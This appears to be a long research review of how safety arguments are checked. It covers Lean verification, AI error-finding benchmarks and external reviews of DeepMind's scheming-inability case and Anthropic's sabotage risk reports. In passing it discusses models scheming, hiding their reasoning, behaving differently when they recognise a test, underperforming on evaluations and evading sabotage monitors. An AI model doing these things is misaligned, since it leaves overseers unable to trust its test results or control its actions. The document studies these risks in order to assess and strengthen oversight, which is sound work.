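The kernel can also be wrong. In August 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, published a post-mortem of a soundness bug in its kernel, meaning a bug that allows the kernel to accept a proof of something false. This seems to undermine Lean verification less than some people concluded, since a bug affects only proofs that happen to use it or that an AI has steered towards it. A worried reader can run the same proof through an independently written kernel, and a false theorem would then pass only if its proof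 used a flaw in each kernel. If both kernels accept the proof, the remaining doubt is almost entirely about the theorem's statement.

### A checked theorem with a different proof

A Lean proof can also establish the right theorem by a different argument from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that relied on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and the claim that both factors are non-negative. At x = 0 that product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Anyone who took this as a check of the original proof would have wrongly concluded that the original was valid.

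Bastounis and colleagues then examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. The proof solves the version of the prize problem with an external force, as Villatoro (2026) notes in *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean*. The group found places where the Lean code and the paper differ.

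- A lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of one function by using m + 4 derivatives of another. The corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker.
- The paper bounds a certain pressure term at *almost every* time, which allows exceptions on a set of measure zero. The Lean proof takes a different route to a different bound, and also shows that the term varies continuously, so its bound holds at *every* time.

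Bastounis and colleagues agree that Lean shows the theorem is correct. They take no position on whether the prose proof is correct, but they argue that it still needs ordinary peer review. They also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This is a worst-case result, like the exponential running time of the simplex algorithm, and doesn't show how hard the problem is for an ordinary paper.

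Two 2026 papers differ on how much it matters whether a formal proof follows the written one. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) argues that once people have checked the statement, the proof's correctness depends only on the kernel, and readers can concentrate on whether the result is significant. On this view, the written proof is an explanation, and an error in it doesn't undermine the theorem. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) places more value on fidelity. If a formal proof follows the written one step by step, a gap in the writing shows up at a particular step, whereas a prover that is free to change the argument may bypass the gap without revealing it. The paper proposes splitting the written proof into segments and formalising each one.

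For a safety argument, I think the answer depends on how people use the proof. If a safety case cites only the final theorem, any valid proof is enough. If engineers reuse a lemma or adapt the reasoning to a new version of the system, they also need the written steps to be correct. An engineer who used the m + 4 bound from the paper would be relying on a claim that the Lean theorem doesn't establish.

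Some tools try to keep the prose and formal versions of an argument consistent. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) describes a system that stops and asks the author whenever a statement has more than one reading, on the grounds that only the author knows which one was meant. The author also decides on any repair that could change what the paper claims. Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich has built HumanLean, which uses AI to help readers find differences between Lean code and prose.

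DeMillo and Lipton (2026) reject the whole approach in *The Industrialization of Noise*. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing it. They now describe OpenAI's 722 papers as industrial pollution because nobody has enough attention to digest them. One of their three main objections is specification, and they are right that somebody has to understand the statement. But a Lean proof reduces how much of a paper people have to read before they can rely on its theorem, and for most theorems what remains is short.

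### Claims about the physical world

Safety cases usually make claims about machines and people, while a proof assistant checks claims about a mathematical model of them. Suppose a warehouse robot travelling at 2 metres per second starts braking 0.6 metres from a wall and decelerates at 4 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), or 0.5 metres, so it is easy to prove that the robot never touches the wall.

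On a wet floor, the robot might brake at only 3 metres per second squared and need 0.67 metres to stop. Or its sensor might take readings only ten times a second, so the robot can get 0.2 metres closer to the wall before it reacts. In either case it hits the wall. The theorem is still true, but its assumptions no longer describe the robot.

The engineers can build these uncertainties into the theorem by replacing the two exact values with bounds. If the robot always brakes at 3 metres per second squared or more and always reacts within a tenth of a second, it will stop before hitting a wall as long as it starts to react more than 0.87 metres away. The engineers still have to test floors to find out whether they are ever slippery enough to bring the braking rate below 3.

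Formally verified software has the same problem. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems that other researchers had formally verified, and found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. The bugs came from false assumptions about the unverified parts, mostly at the boundary between verified and unverified code. Assumptions about memory chips can also be false. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads one row of memory so often that bits flip in the neighbouring rows. A proof can't catch this if it assumes that memory keeps whatever the program wrote there.

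Claims about people are especially hard to test. Irving (2023) formalised in Lean a theorem about debate, a proposal for supervising AI in which two systems argue and a judge with less computing power decides between them. The theorem guarantees the right outcome with a probability of at least 3/5, whether the disputed claim is true or false. It treats human judgement as an oracle that gives each answer to a question with a fixed probability. Lean can confirm that the guarantee follows from this assumption, but only experiments can show how far a tired or flattered judge departs from it.

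Researchers disagree about how much formal methods can prove about AI safety. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", in which developers would combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in the model. Andrew Dickson replied the same year that the threats people worry about most involve systems such as human bodies and societies, which nobody can model or measure in enough detail for a proof about the model to hold in the real world.

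Dalrymple and colleagues allow the model to be uncertain or deliberately pessimistic, which answers part of Dickson's objection. A model that allows for every braking rate of 3 or more is much easier to defend than one that assumes exactly 4. Engineers can measure braking rates on the worst floor in the building, but nobody yet knows what to measure to put a comparable limit on how people will respond to a persuasive AI.

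## How well AI reviewers find errors

Translating a safety argument into Lean takes a lot of work, and much of the argument may have no formal version. It takes much less work to have an AI reviewer, a language model, look for errors in the prose. The reviewer can raise false alarms or miss real errors. Its precision is the share of its flags that point to real errors, and its recall is the share of errors that it flags. If it raises ten flags in a paper with eight errors, and four of the flags point to different errors, its precision is 40 percent and its recall is 50 percent.

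To measure recall, a tester has to know which errors the papers contain. The tester can plant errors in sound papers, but planted errors may be unlike the ones people make. Papers whose authors have admitted a mistake contain natural errors, but the tester knows only about those that somebody has already noticed. In an open search, the AI reviewer reads ordinary papers and somebody checks whatever it flags. This measures precision on natural errors but leaves recall unknown. *From Euler to Today* (2025) describes an automated open search of more than 37,000 mathematics papers on the preprint server arXiv, which found mistakes even in work by Leonhard Euler.

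### Two tests from 2025

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a test built from 91 errors in 83 published papers. It includes only errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged, 59 of which led to corrections and 32 to retractions. Ten models read the papers, including the figures, and listed every error they could find. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1 percent and a precision of 6.1 percent.

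The precision figure is hard to interpret because Son and colleagues counted any flag outside their list as false. o3's scores imply that it raised about 3.8 flags per paper, while the list has about 1.1 errors per paper. At that rate, its measured precision could not have exceeded about 29 percent, even if every flag had been right. Son and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that the models had found real errors outside the list, because experts in their case studies saw the models make mistakes typical of students.

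Running o3 four times and pooling the flags raised the share of errors found to 37.8 percent. If every error had the same chance of being found in each run, four runs would have found more than half, so some errors must be consistently hard for the model to find. o3 found 62.6 percent of the errors in equations and proofs over four runs, but none of the duplicated images.

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted errors in papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference by having two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5, rewrite passages so that a key claim no longer held. Filtering out trivial changes left 713 planted errors. Five models then ranked the passages they considered most likely to contain an error. GPT 5 did best, with the planted error among its top ten passages 39.1 percent of the time and among its top three 19.2 percent. GPT 5 had also written 265 of the errors, which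 may have made them easier or harder for it to find, but it still came first on a score meant to adjust for such effects.

Xi and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 struggled to find the flaws in 13 papers when told to review them, but did better when told to look for errors.

Newer models have long since surpassed the ones in both tests, so these 2025 scores are not a guide to how well current reviewers find errors.

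### Flags that people checked

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used both an open search for errors and a test with planted errors. They ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 published AI papers. One pass listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and a second pass removed flags that looked like false alarms. The checker raised at least one flag in 99.2 percent of the papers and averaged 4.7 flags per paper. More than half of the flags were about mathematics.

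To estimate precision, Bianchi and colleagues took 60 papers in which the checker had reported at least one potentially serious mistake. They judged all 316 flags in those papers themselves and confirmed 263, or 83.2 percent. This is far above SPOT's 6.1 percent, although the researchers were grading their own system and papers with a serious flag may not be typical. Part of the gap must come from SPOT's scoring rule, which would have counted most of the 263 confirmed mistakes as false alarms because no author had admitted to them.

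To estimate recall, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. Their checker found 60 percent of them overall and 66.7 percent of those in mathematics. GPT 5 scored only 39.1 percent on FLAWS, where every planted error undermined a central claim and the model had ten guesses. Many of the mistakes in the Bianchi test were easier, such as wrong citations, and the checker could raise any number of flags. A reviewer's recall is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the errors it was tested on.

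If 83 percent of the checker's 4.7 flags per paper are right, it finds about 3.9 real mistakes per paper. If those are 60 percent of the total, the average paper has roughly 6.5. Most of the 263 confirmed mistakes were minor, but people rated 86 as potentially serious. The checker gave the same rating to 62 of those, so a reader who looked only at the flags it marked as serious would have missed the other 24.

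One flagged proof, from a 2021 paper on neural networks for graphs, has the kind of gap a hurried reader would miss. The paper claimed that its method never gives two different graphs the same code. The method gathers the values at a graph's end nodes into a single collection, and the proof assumed that two graphs with equal collections have the same end nodes with the same value at each. But equal collections show only that the same values occur. If one graph has 3 at node A and 5 at node B, and another has 5 at A and 3 at B, both collections contain 3 and 5.

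### Counterexamples to main theorems

In October 2026 MathArena, a project that tests language models on mathematics, published an open search for counterexamples. Tim Gehrunger, one of its five authors, summarised it in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from each paper and tried to find an explicit counterexample to one of them. The table gives the share of papers with each kind of finding.

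| Finding | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge: the intent is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The model reported a counterexample in nearly two thirds of the earlier papers. In more than 40 percent of those papers, the counterexample was an edge finding, like the bound in *Formal Conjectures* that failed only at n = 0. The rate of major errors is similar to that in Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, where 4 percent of records list a refuted key result, although the two projects chose papers and defined errors differently.

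Gehrunger writes that a further step "verified and classified" each counterexample by severity, but doesn't say whether people or software did this. The omission matters more for the severity ratings than for the counterexamples, because anyone can check whether a theorem fails at n = 0, while deciding whether the author clearly meant to exclude that case takes some knowledge of the field.

Proofs and Prompts offers two explanations for the fall in the later papers. Some authors may have run an AI check and fixed what it found before posting. Gehrunger thinks this is likely, because many colleagues say they now do it. The other explanation is that more of the recent papers are partly AI-generated, and a model may have more trouble finding errors in an AI-generated argument. More than a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged AI use in that period.

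The newer papers are more reliable if authors are fixing errors, but they may be no better if AI-written errors are harder for a model to detect. In that case, the clean results from AI reviewers are misleading.

The figures fit the first explanation slightly better. Edge findings fell by about a fifth, minor errors by about half and major errors by about three quarters, as one would expect if authors repair serious mistakes and leave gaps that any reader would fill. But the drop in major errors rests on only two papers with such errors in the later group. The earlier rate would have produced about eight, and at that rate chance alone would produce two or fewer about 1 percent of the time. A better test would plant the same errors in human-written and AI-written proofs and compare how many the model finds in each.

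Bianchi and colleagues found that flagged mistakes in papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. They also found a rise when they checked only the first ten pages, so longer appendices can't fully explain the increase.

### When the reviewer finds nothing

In a much smaller search, described in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers in familiar research areas. The AI flagged a mistake in five papers, and all five mistakes turned out to be real. This is encouraging, but the true precision could be well below 100 percent. If only 60 percent of such flags were correct, there would still be about an 8 percent chance that all five would be correct.

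One of the five was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol reported that the proof of Theorem 17 described certain sets incorrectly, but that the theorem still seemed to hold with the description corrected. The paper's other author had found the same problem a few months earlier.

A search for counterexamples to the theorem would have missed this mistake, because a true theorem has no counterexamples. If flawed proofs of true claims are much more common than false claims, as *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* suggests, the MathArena method misses the more common kind of error. Flaws of this kind matter to an engineer who reuses the proof, not just the theorem.

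Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers, and warns that a clean result gives much less assurance than a Lean certificate. Suppose half of all arguments contain one error, and a reviewer catches 60 percent of errors and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 arguments, it flags 30 and passes 70, of which 20 still contain an error. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of an error only from 50 percent to about 29 percent. A second review helps less if it misses the same errors, as o3 seems to have done on SPOT.

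Confirmed errors are also easy to lose track of. Journals rarely publish corrections, so Castillo-Ramirez suggests linking each paper to a public record of reported mistakes. The cryptographer D. J. Bernstein keeps a list of sources that report errors in published proofs. A recent entry is from the company Axiom, which in October 2026 gave counterexamples to more than 30 published claims about the classification of finite simple groups.

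### Judging safety proposals

Much reasoning about AI safety concerns questions that no single counterexample can settle, such as whether an experiment would tell us anything useful about deceptive models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models make such judgements by giving them 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asking which proposal in each pair an experienced researcher preferred.

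Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set of three alone, then discussed their disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. The test included a pair of proposals only if one researcher's revised scores for them differed by at least two points and that researcher reported strong confidence in both. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs.

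These filters were necessary because, before discussion, one researcher's preference matched another's 53 percent of the time, little better than chance. Among confident preferences after discussion, agreement rose to 68 percent.

Baig and colleagues estimate human agreement with the labels at 77 percent on the final 92 pairs. Often only the person who set the label had read both proposals, so the team drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with that person, and compared the two scores. Agreement was 83 percent on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

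The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60 percent of the time at its highest effort setting and 48 percent at its lowest. The other models scored between about 41 percent and the high fifties, which is consistent with guessing. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank the models.

Two biases account for part of the shortfall. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. This lowered accuracy most when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs that came from different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that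 came from the same question. Hiding the question improved the models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Given these results, Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave neither side a fair chance. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and couldn't search the web. Another commenter asked about letting several models debate, since the researchers could talk to one another. Letting the models write more, search the web or debate might raise their scores, and giving the researchers more time might change the labels.

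### Why a counterexample is easier to check

A theorem must hold in every case it covers, so one failing case refutes it. Castillo-Ramirez points out that if someone claims a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows why, a mathematician can check this in a few minutes, while certifying every proof in the paper could take weeks. The calculation comes out the same whether the case came from an expert, a biased model or a random search.

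An AI reviewer can be useful despite many false alarms if its counterexamples are quick to check. If a reviewer proposes 20 counterexamples and only two are right, a precision of 10 percent, someone who spends five minutes on each can still find both errors in under two hours.

Nobody can check a judgement of merit in this way. TASTE uses researchers' preferences between pairs of proposals as its labels, so it marks a model wrong for disagreeing with them even if the model's choice is better. The only available check is to ask more people, and they disagree with the label on these pairs about a quarter of the time.

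Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions to find out why the researchers disagreed. In 17 percent of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Rereading the proposal or searching the literature can settle those disagreements. The most common cause, at 23 percent, was different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Another 21 percent came from giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty, and no experiment can determine which weights are right.

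Researchers can check factual disagreements by running the experiment. *TasteVal* (2026) scores research judgement against experimental results instead of opinions, and Claude Opus 5.5 beats the expert baseline on it. Poor scores on TASTE may therefore reflect the labels as much as the models' judgement.

### From theorems to safety arguments

None of these studies tested AI reviewers on safety arguments. Theorems are a favourable case for reviewers because they state exactly what they cover. TASTE is closer in subject, but its task is to choose the better of two research plans, not to judge whether an argument is valid. A safety argument usually contains some claims that a single counterexample could refute and others that reviewers can assess only by judgement.

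A claim's wording often determines whether a reviewer can test it. Suppose an author claims that a monitor "will catch most sabotage attempts", and a reviewer describes an attempt that it would miss. The author can reply that "most" allows for exceptions. If the claim is that the monitor catches every attempt that changes a protected file, the same attempt refutes it if it changes such a file. If the claim is that the monitor catches at least 95 percent of the attempts in a named test set, anyone with the test set can check it by counting the attempts the monitor catches.

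MathArena's severity classes don't carry over directly either. In the example where the safe plan scores at least as high as every other plan, a reviewer might point out that two plans could tie at 5. A mathematician would probably call this an edge finding because the designers clearly meant that the safe plan wins, even though proving that it wins was most of what they had to do. To classify the gap, a reviewer has to know whether ties or near-ties occur in the actual system, which may not be stated in the argument.

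Some errors lie outside the text. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes Richard Hamming, a mathematician whose colleague asked him to check a calculation of the probability that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. The arithmetic seemed correct to Hamming, but he could not vouch for the formulas for how oxygen and nitrogen would behave, because no experiment had reached the necessary energies. The colleague replied that he had wanted Hamming to check the arithmetic, not the physics.

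## What reviews of real safety cases have found

Reviewers of real safety cases have found faults both in steps that anyone can check, like the arithmetic Hamming looked over, and in premises about the world that need evidence, like the physics he couldn't vouch for.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many safety cases follow a structure called claims, arguments and evidence. The author starts with a top-level claim and keeps dividing it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. At each division, the author gives an argument for why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one.

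For the warehouse robot that travels at 2 metres per second, the top-level claim might be that it never hits a wall. The smaller claims are that it always brakes at 3 metres per second squared or more, reacts within a tenth of a second, and detects every wall from more than 0.87 metres away. The argument is the stopping-distance calculation, and the evidence includes braking tests. A defeater can cast doubt on a claim (the sensor may miss glass walls), the argument (the calculation assumes a level floor) or the evidence (the engineers tested only dry floors).

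Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires the author to deal with every defeater. The engineers could refute the defeater about dry floors by testing the wettest floor in the building. If they can't refute a defeater, they can change the system or narrow the claim. Otherwise they have to accept it as a residual doubt, assess the remaining risk, and explain why that risk is acceptable.

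Small doubts about the components of a safety case add up quickly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied the method to part of a case about cyberattacks, in which seven components all had to hold. Reaching 95 percent confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3 percent confidence in each component. Adding the seven doubts of 0.7 percent gives a total doubt of 4.9 percent, and multiplying the seven probabilities gives almost the same result. With 95 percent confidence in each component, confidence in the conclusion would be only 65 percent if the doubts are added, or 70 percent if the probabilities are multiplied.

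An argument that needs only one of two claims to be true is much less demanding than one that needs both. If the claims are independent and each has a 90 percent chance of being true, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one is true. Google DeepMind used an argument of this form.

### The review of Google DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. In April 2026, six outside reviewers published their assessment in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They had each worked on it for about a day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months between them. DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before the review began and had a chance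 to comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

DeepMind argues that a misaligned model can cause severe harm only if it has both stealth equal to that of the most capable humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what it is and the circumstances it is in. It then uses test results to argue that the model lacks at least one of these abilities. The logic is valid, because if severe harm requires both abilities, a misaligned model that lacks either one can't cause it.

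The reviewers dispute the first part, arguing that a model with stealth but no situational awareness could cause severe harm if its users supplied the information it lacked. They add that a model with situational awareness but no stealth might not need to hide if the people around it supported what it was doing. The table shows which models each view treats as safe.

| Abilities the model has | If severe harm needs both | If either could be enough |
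|---|---|---|
| Neither | Safe | Safe |
| Stealth only | Safe | Possibly unsafe |
| Situational awareness only | Safe | Possibly unsafe |
| Both | Possibly unsafe | Possibly unsafe |

The reviewers recommend that DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities, which would be harder to establish. If DeepMind were 90 percent sure that the model lacked each ability, and the two were independent, it could be 99 percent sure that the model lacked at least one but only 81 percent sure that it lacked both. The 99 percent figure is probably too high, because developers are working to improve many of the skills behind both abilities, so a model that has one is more likely to have the other.

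In two historical counterexamples, the harm required neither ability. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The reviewers use these cases to challenge DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, from which DeepMind inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. If accidents of this kind count, even the first row of the table is wrong, and showing that a model lacks both abilities would not show that it can't cause severe harm.

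The counterexamples refute the premise as DeepMind worded it, but they are weaker evidence against what DeepMind seems to have meant. The paragraph supporting the premise is about employees who try to sabotage or take over a company, and neither the CrowdStrike nor the Knight Capital incident was sabotage. To refute the narrower premise, the reviewers would need an example in which someone without exceptional skill did such harm on purpose.

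### Edge-case faults and missing evidence in the DeepMind case

The top-level claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but most of the paper argues only that it could not do so by scheming. Taken literally, the claim also covers harm from honest mistakes and misuse, which the argument doesn't address. The reviewers understood the broad wording to be deliberate. DeepMind had assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. Narrowing the claim would repair the argument, but another safety case would then have to cover the remaining kinds of harm.

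DeepMind also set no threshold for severe harm, and in a separate paper it left the exact threshold for society to decide. The reviewers needed one, so they chose losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Their definition has small errors at its boundaries, though any reader would see what they meant. The range for deaths ends at 1,000, and it includes an incident with exactly 100 deaths, while the appendix requires more than 100.

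The choice of threshold has more serious effects. Knight Capital lost less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so its loss isn't an example of severe harm by their own definition. The CrowdStrike outage qualifies if the cost estimate is right. According to the reviewers, New York's RAISE Act sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people. An accident that killed 70 would meet that threshold but not the reviewers'.

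Another boundary fault is that the case treats a model as either able or unable to scheme, although it might be able to scheme only some of the time. One of the reviewers noticed this on first reading, but they list it among the points they would have developed with more time. They did object that DeepMind had chosen a pass mark for situational awareness arbitrarily.

Better wording would not fix the other main faults, because they concern missing evidence.

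- DeepMind labelled its support for the premise about human oversight "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found neither, only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees.
- DeepMind cited two sources as expert consensus that severe harm requires basic situational awareness. The reviewers thought they showed only that such awareness is relevant to safety and comes in degrees.
- The tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on those particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack the same abilities in use. They mainly examined the model alone, without the tools and memory it might have in a deployed system.
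- DeepMind did not prove that the model had tried its best on the tests.

The reviewers praised the case for its clear structure and thoughtful tests, and for avoiding the harder problem of proving that a model is aligned. They also praised DeepMind for releasing the tests and for being unusually open about possible defeaters. DeepMind had already identified many of the doubts on the reviewers' list, including that its human comparison scores were few and noisy. But it did not take the next step in Assurance 2.0, which is to estimate the remaining risk and give a reason for accepting it.

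The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment. They also tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of authors who want to show that it is safe. They thought the gaps reflected the state of the field more than any failing particular to DeepMind.

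### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do and what risks they pose, had much closer contact with the developer it reviewed. Between October 2025 and May 2026, it published reviews of three Anthropic documents. In each, Anthropic argued that some catastrophic risk from its models was very low.

| Review | Models covered | METR's view of the main conclusion | Issues METR dropped after revisions |
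|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agrees | Significant issues fell from 6 to 3, minor ones from 17 to 9 |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Agrees | 2 significant, 6 minor |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models | Agrees, but because of outside evidence | 1 significant, 1 minor |

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft of its own internal review and sample data from its tests. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had put no direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could make the reasoning look more innocent than it is. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that it might not have been, and revised its report.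 Treating small quantities as negligible also caused many of the flaws in the clock-algorithm proof.

METR's main dispute in that review was over the limits of Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but pointed out that Anthropic hadn't defined "complex" precisely and had relied on the claim where the task might be simple. For example, a model might recognise that it is being tested without having to reason at length.

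Anthropic again supplied an unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026). METR's two largest disagreements were about evidence. METR thought the model might behave differently when it recognised a test, and that Anthropic had little evidence on the upper limit of the model's abilities.

Some of the smaller issues were edge-case faults. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power, but the scan failed to run on 4 percent of the tasks, so even a clean result for every scanned task would leave those unchecked. Anthropic had people do a basic check of those tasks, which removed much of METR's concern. METR also noticed that the new report omitted an assumption stated in the 2025 version, that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale.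 Without this assumption, the argument about sabotage at other developers would be much weaker. Like the missing condition in matching with contracts, the assumption may well be true, but readers need to know that the conclusion depends on it.

The third review concerned the risk that a model could automate research and development. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. Most of its autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

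METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that the lowest answer employees could choose in a survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The survey would have given the same result whether every employee thought the chance was 49 percent or zero. METR suggests adding an option for a chance below 1 percent, or letting people give any percentage.

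At first, five of the 16 employees did not choose the lowest answer. Three said such a replacement was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) describes this as counting a missing response as a negative one. An accurate report would have said that 15 participants put the chance below 50 percent and one did not say.

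METR also found a missing case in the argument itself. Ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a model that does all the engineering and experiments while people choose the research direction. Such a model might speed up AI progress enough to create the same risks.

Despite these flaws in the report's argument, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the report, namely its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It dropped its objection to the missing response because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording, but it kept its objection to the 50 percent option.

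Close contact with the company makes reviewers less independent. Anthropic could veto publication of both 2026 reviews, although METR reports only one small change, the rewording of a minor issue to protect confidential information. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. Outside review is also not automatic. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an external review of the company's August 2026 report but had not done so.

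### OpenAI's plans and safeguards

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that such cases could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

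In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage of a model's life. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what they can affect. When staff use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, OpenAI adds protections against misuse and misalignment at scale. A safety case would also need an argument that these safeguards are enough.

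Outside organisations will have some chance to check OpenAI's work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first groups to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, the areas where METR's agreement with Anthropic was weakest.

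### Fallacies in older safety arguments

Other industries have had safety cases for much longer. In 2006 William Greenwell, John Knight, Michael Holloway and Jacob Pease published a taxonomy that sorts 33 fallacies in safety arguments into eight groups. They based it partly on a survey of three real arguments, two about European air traffic and one about a Swiss store for nuclear waste.

Several of the 33 fallacies in the taxonomy describe faults that reviewers later found in AI safety cases. One is suppressed quantification, where a claim doesn't make clear whether it applies to all cases or only some. Another is the false dichotomy, which fairly describes an argument that considers full automation of research and no automation but nothing in between. The taxonomy shows which mistakes to look for, but three arguments are too few to estimate how often safety cases contain them.

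### Defeaters written by AI

Reviewers can also ask a language model to suggest defeaters. In 2024, Usman Gohar and colleagues ran early tests of a process for this, called CoDefeater, on two systems. The language models found some defeaters experts already knew about and some plausible new ones.

A suggested defeater is useful only if it identifies a real weakness, and experts often disagree about its quality. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) studied 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written for an earlier experiment, 75 about a car's adaptive cruise control and 97 about the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Two reviewers had scored how well each defeater explained what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered, each on a scale from 0 to 2. One defeater, which warned that the collider's safety depended entirely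 on a single system for detecting stray particles, scored 2 for what and where but only 1 for why.

The table shows how much the reviewers agreed, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | Large Hadron Collider |
|---|---|---|
| What the flaw is | 0.383 | 0.167 |
| Where it is | 0.442 | 0.329 |
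| Why it matters | −0.024 | 0.147 |

The negative figure makes the reviewers' disagreement look greater than it was. They gave the same "why" score to 42 of the 75 cruise-control defeaters (56 percent), but chance alone would have produced about 57 percent agreement because both gave most defeaters the top score. They did not agree on which defeaters were weaker, but both thought that most gave a specific and reasonable explanation.

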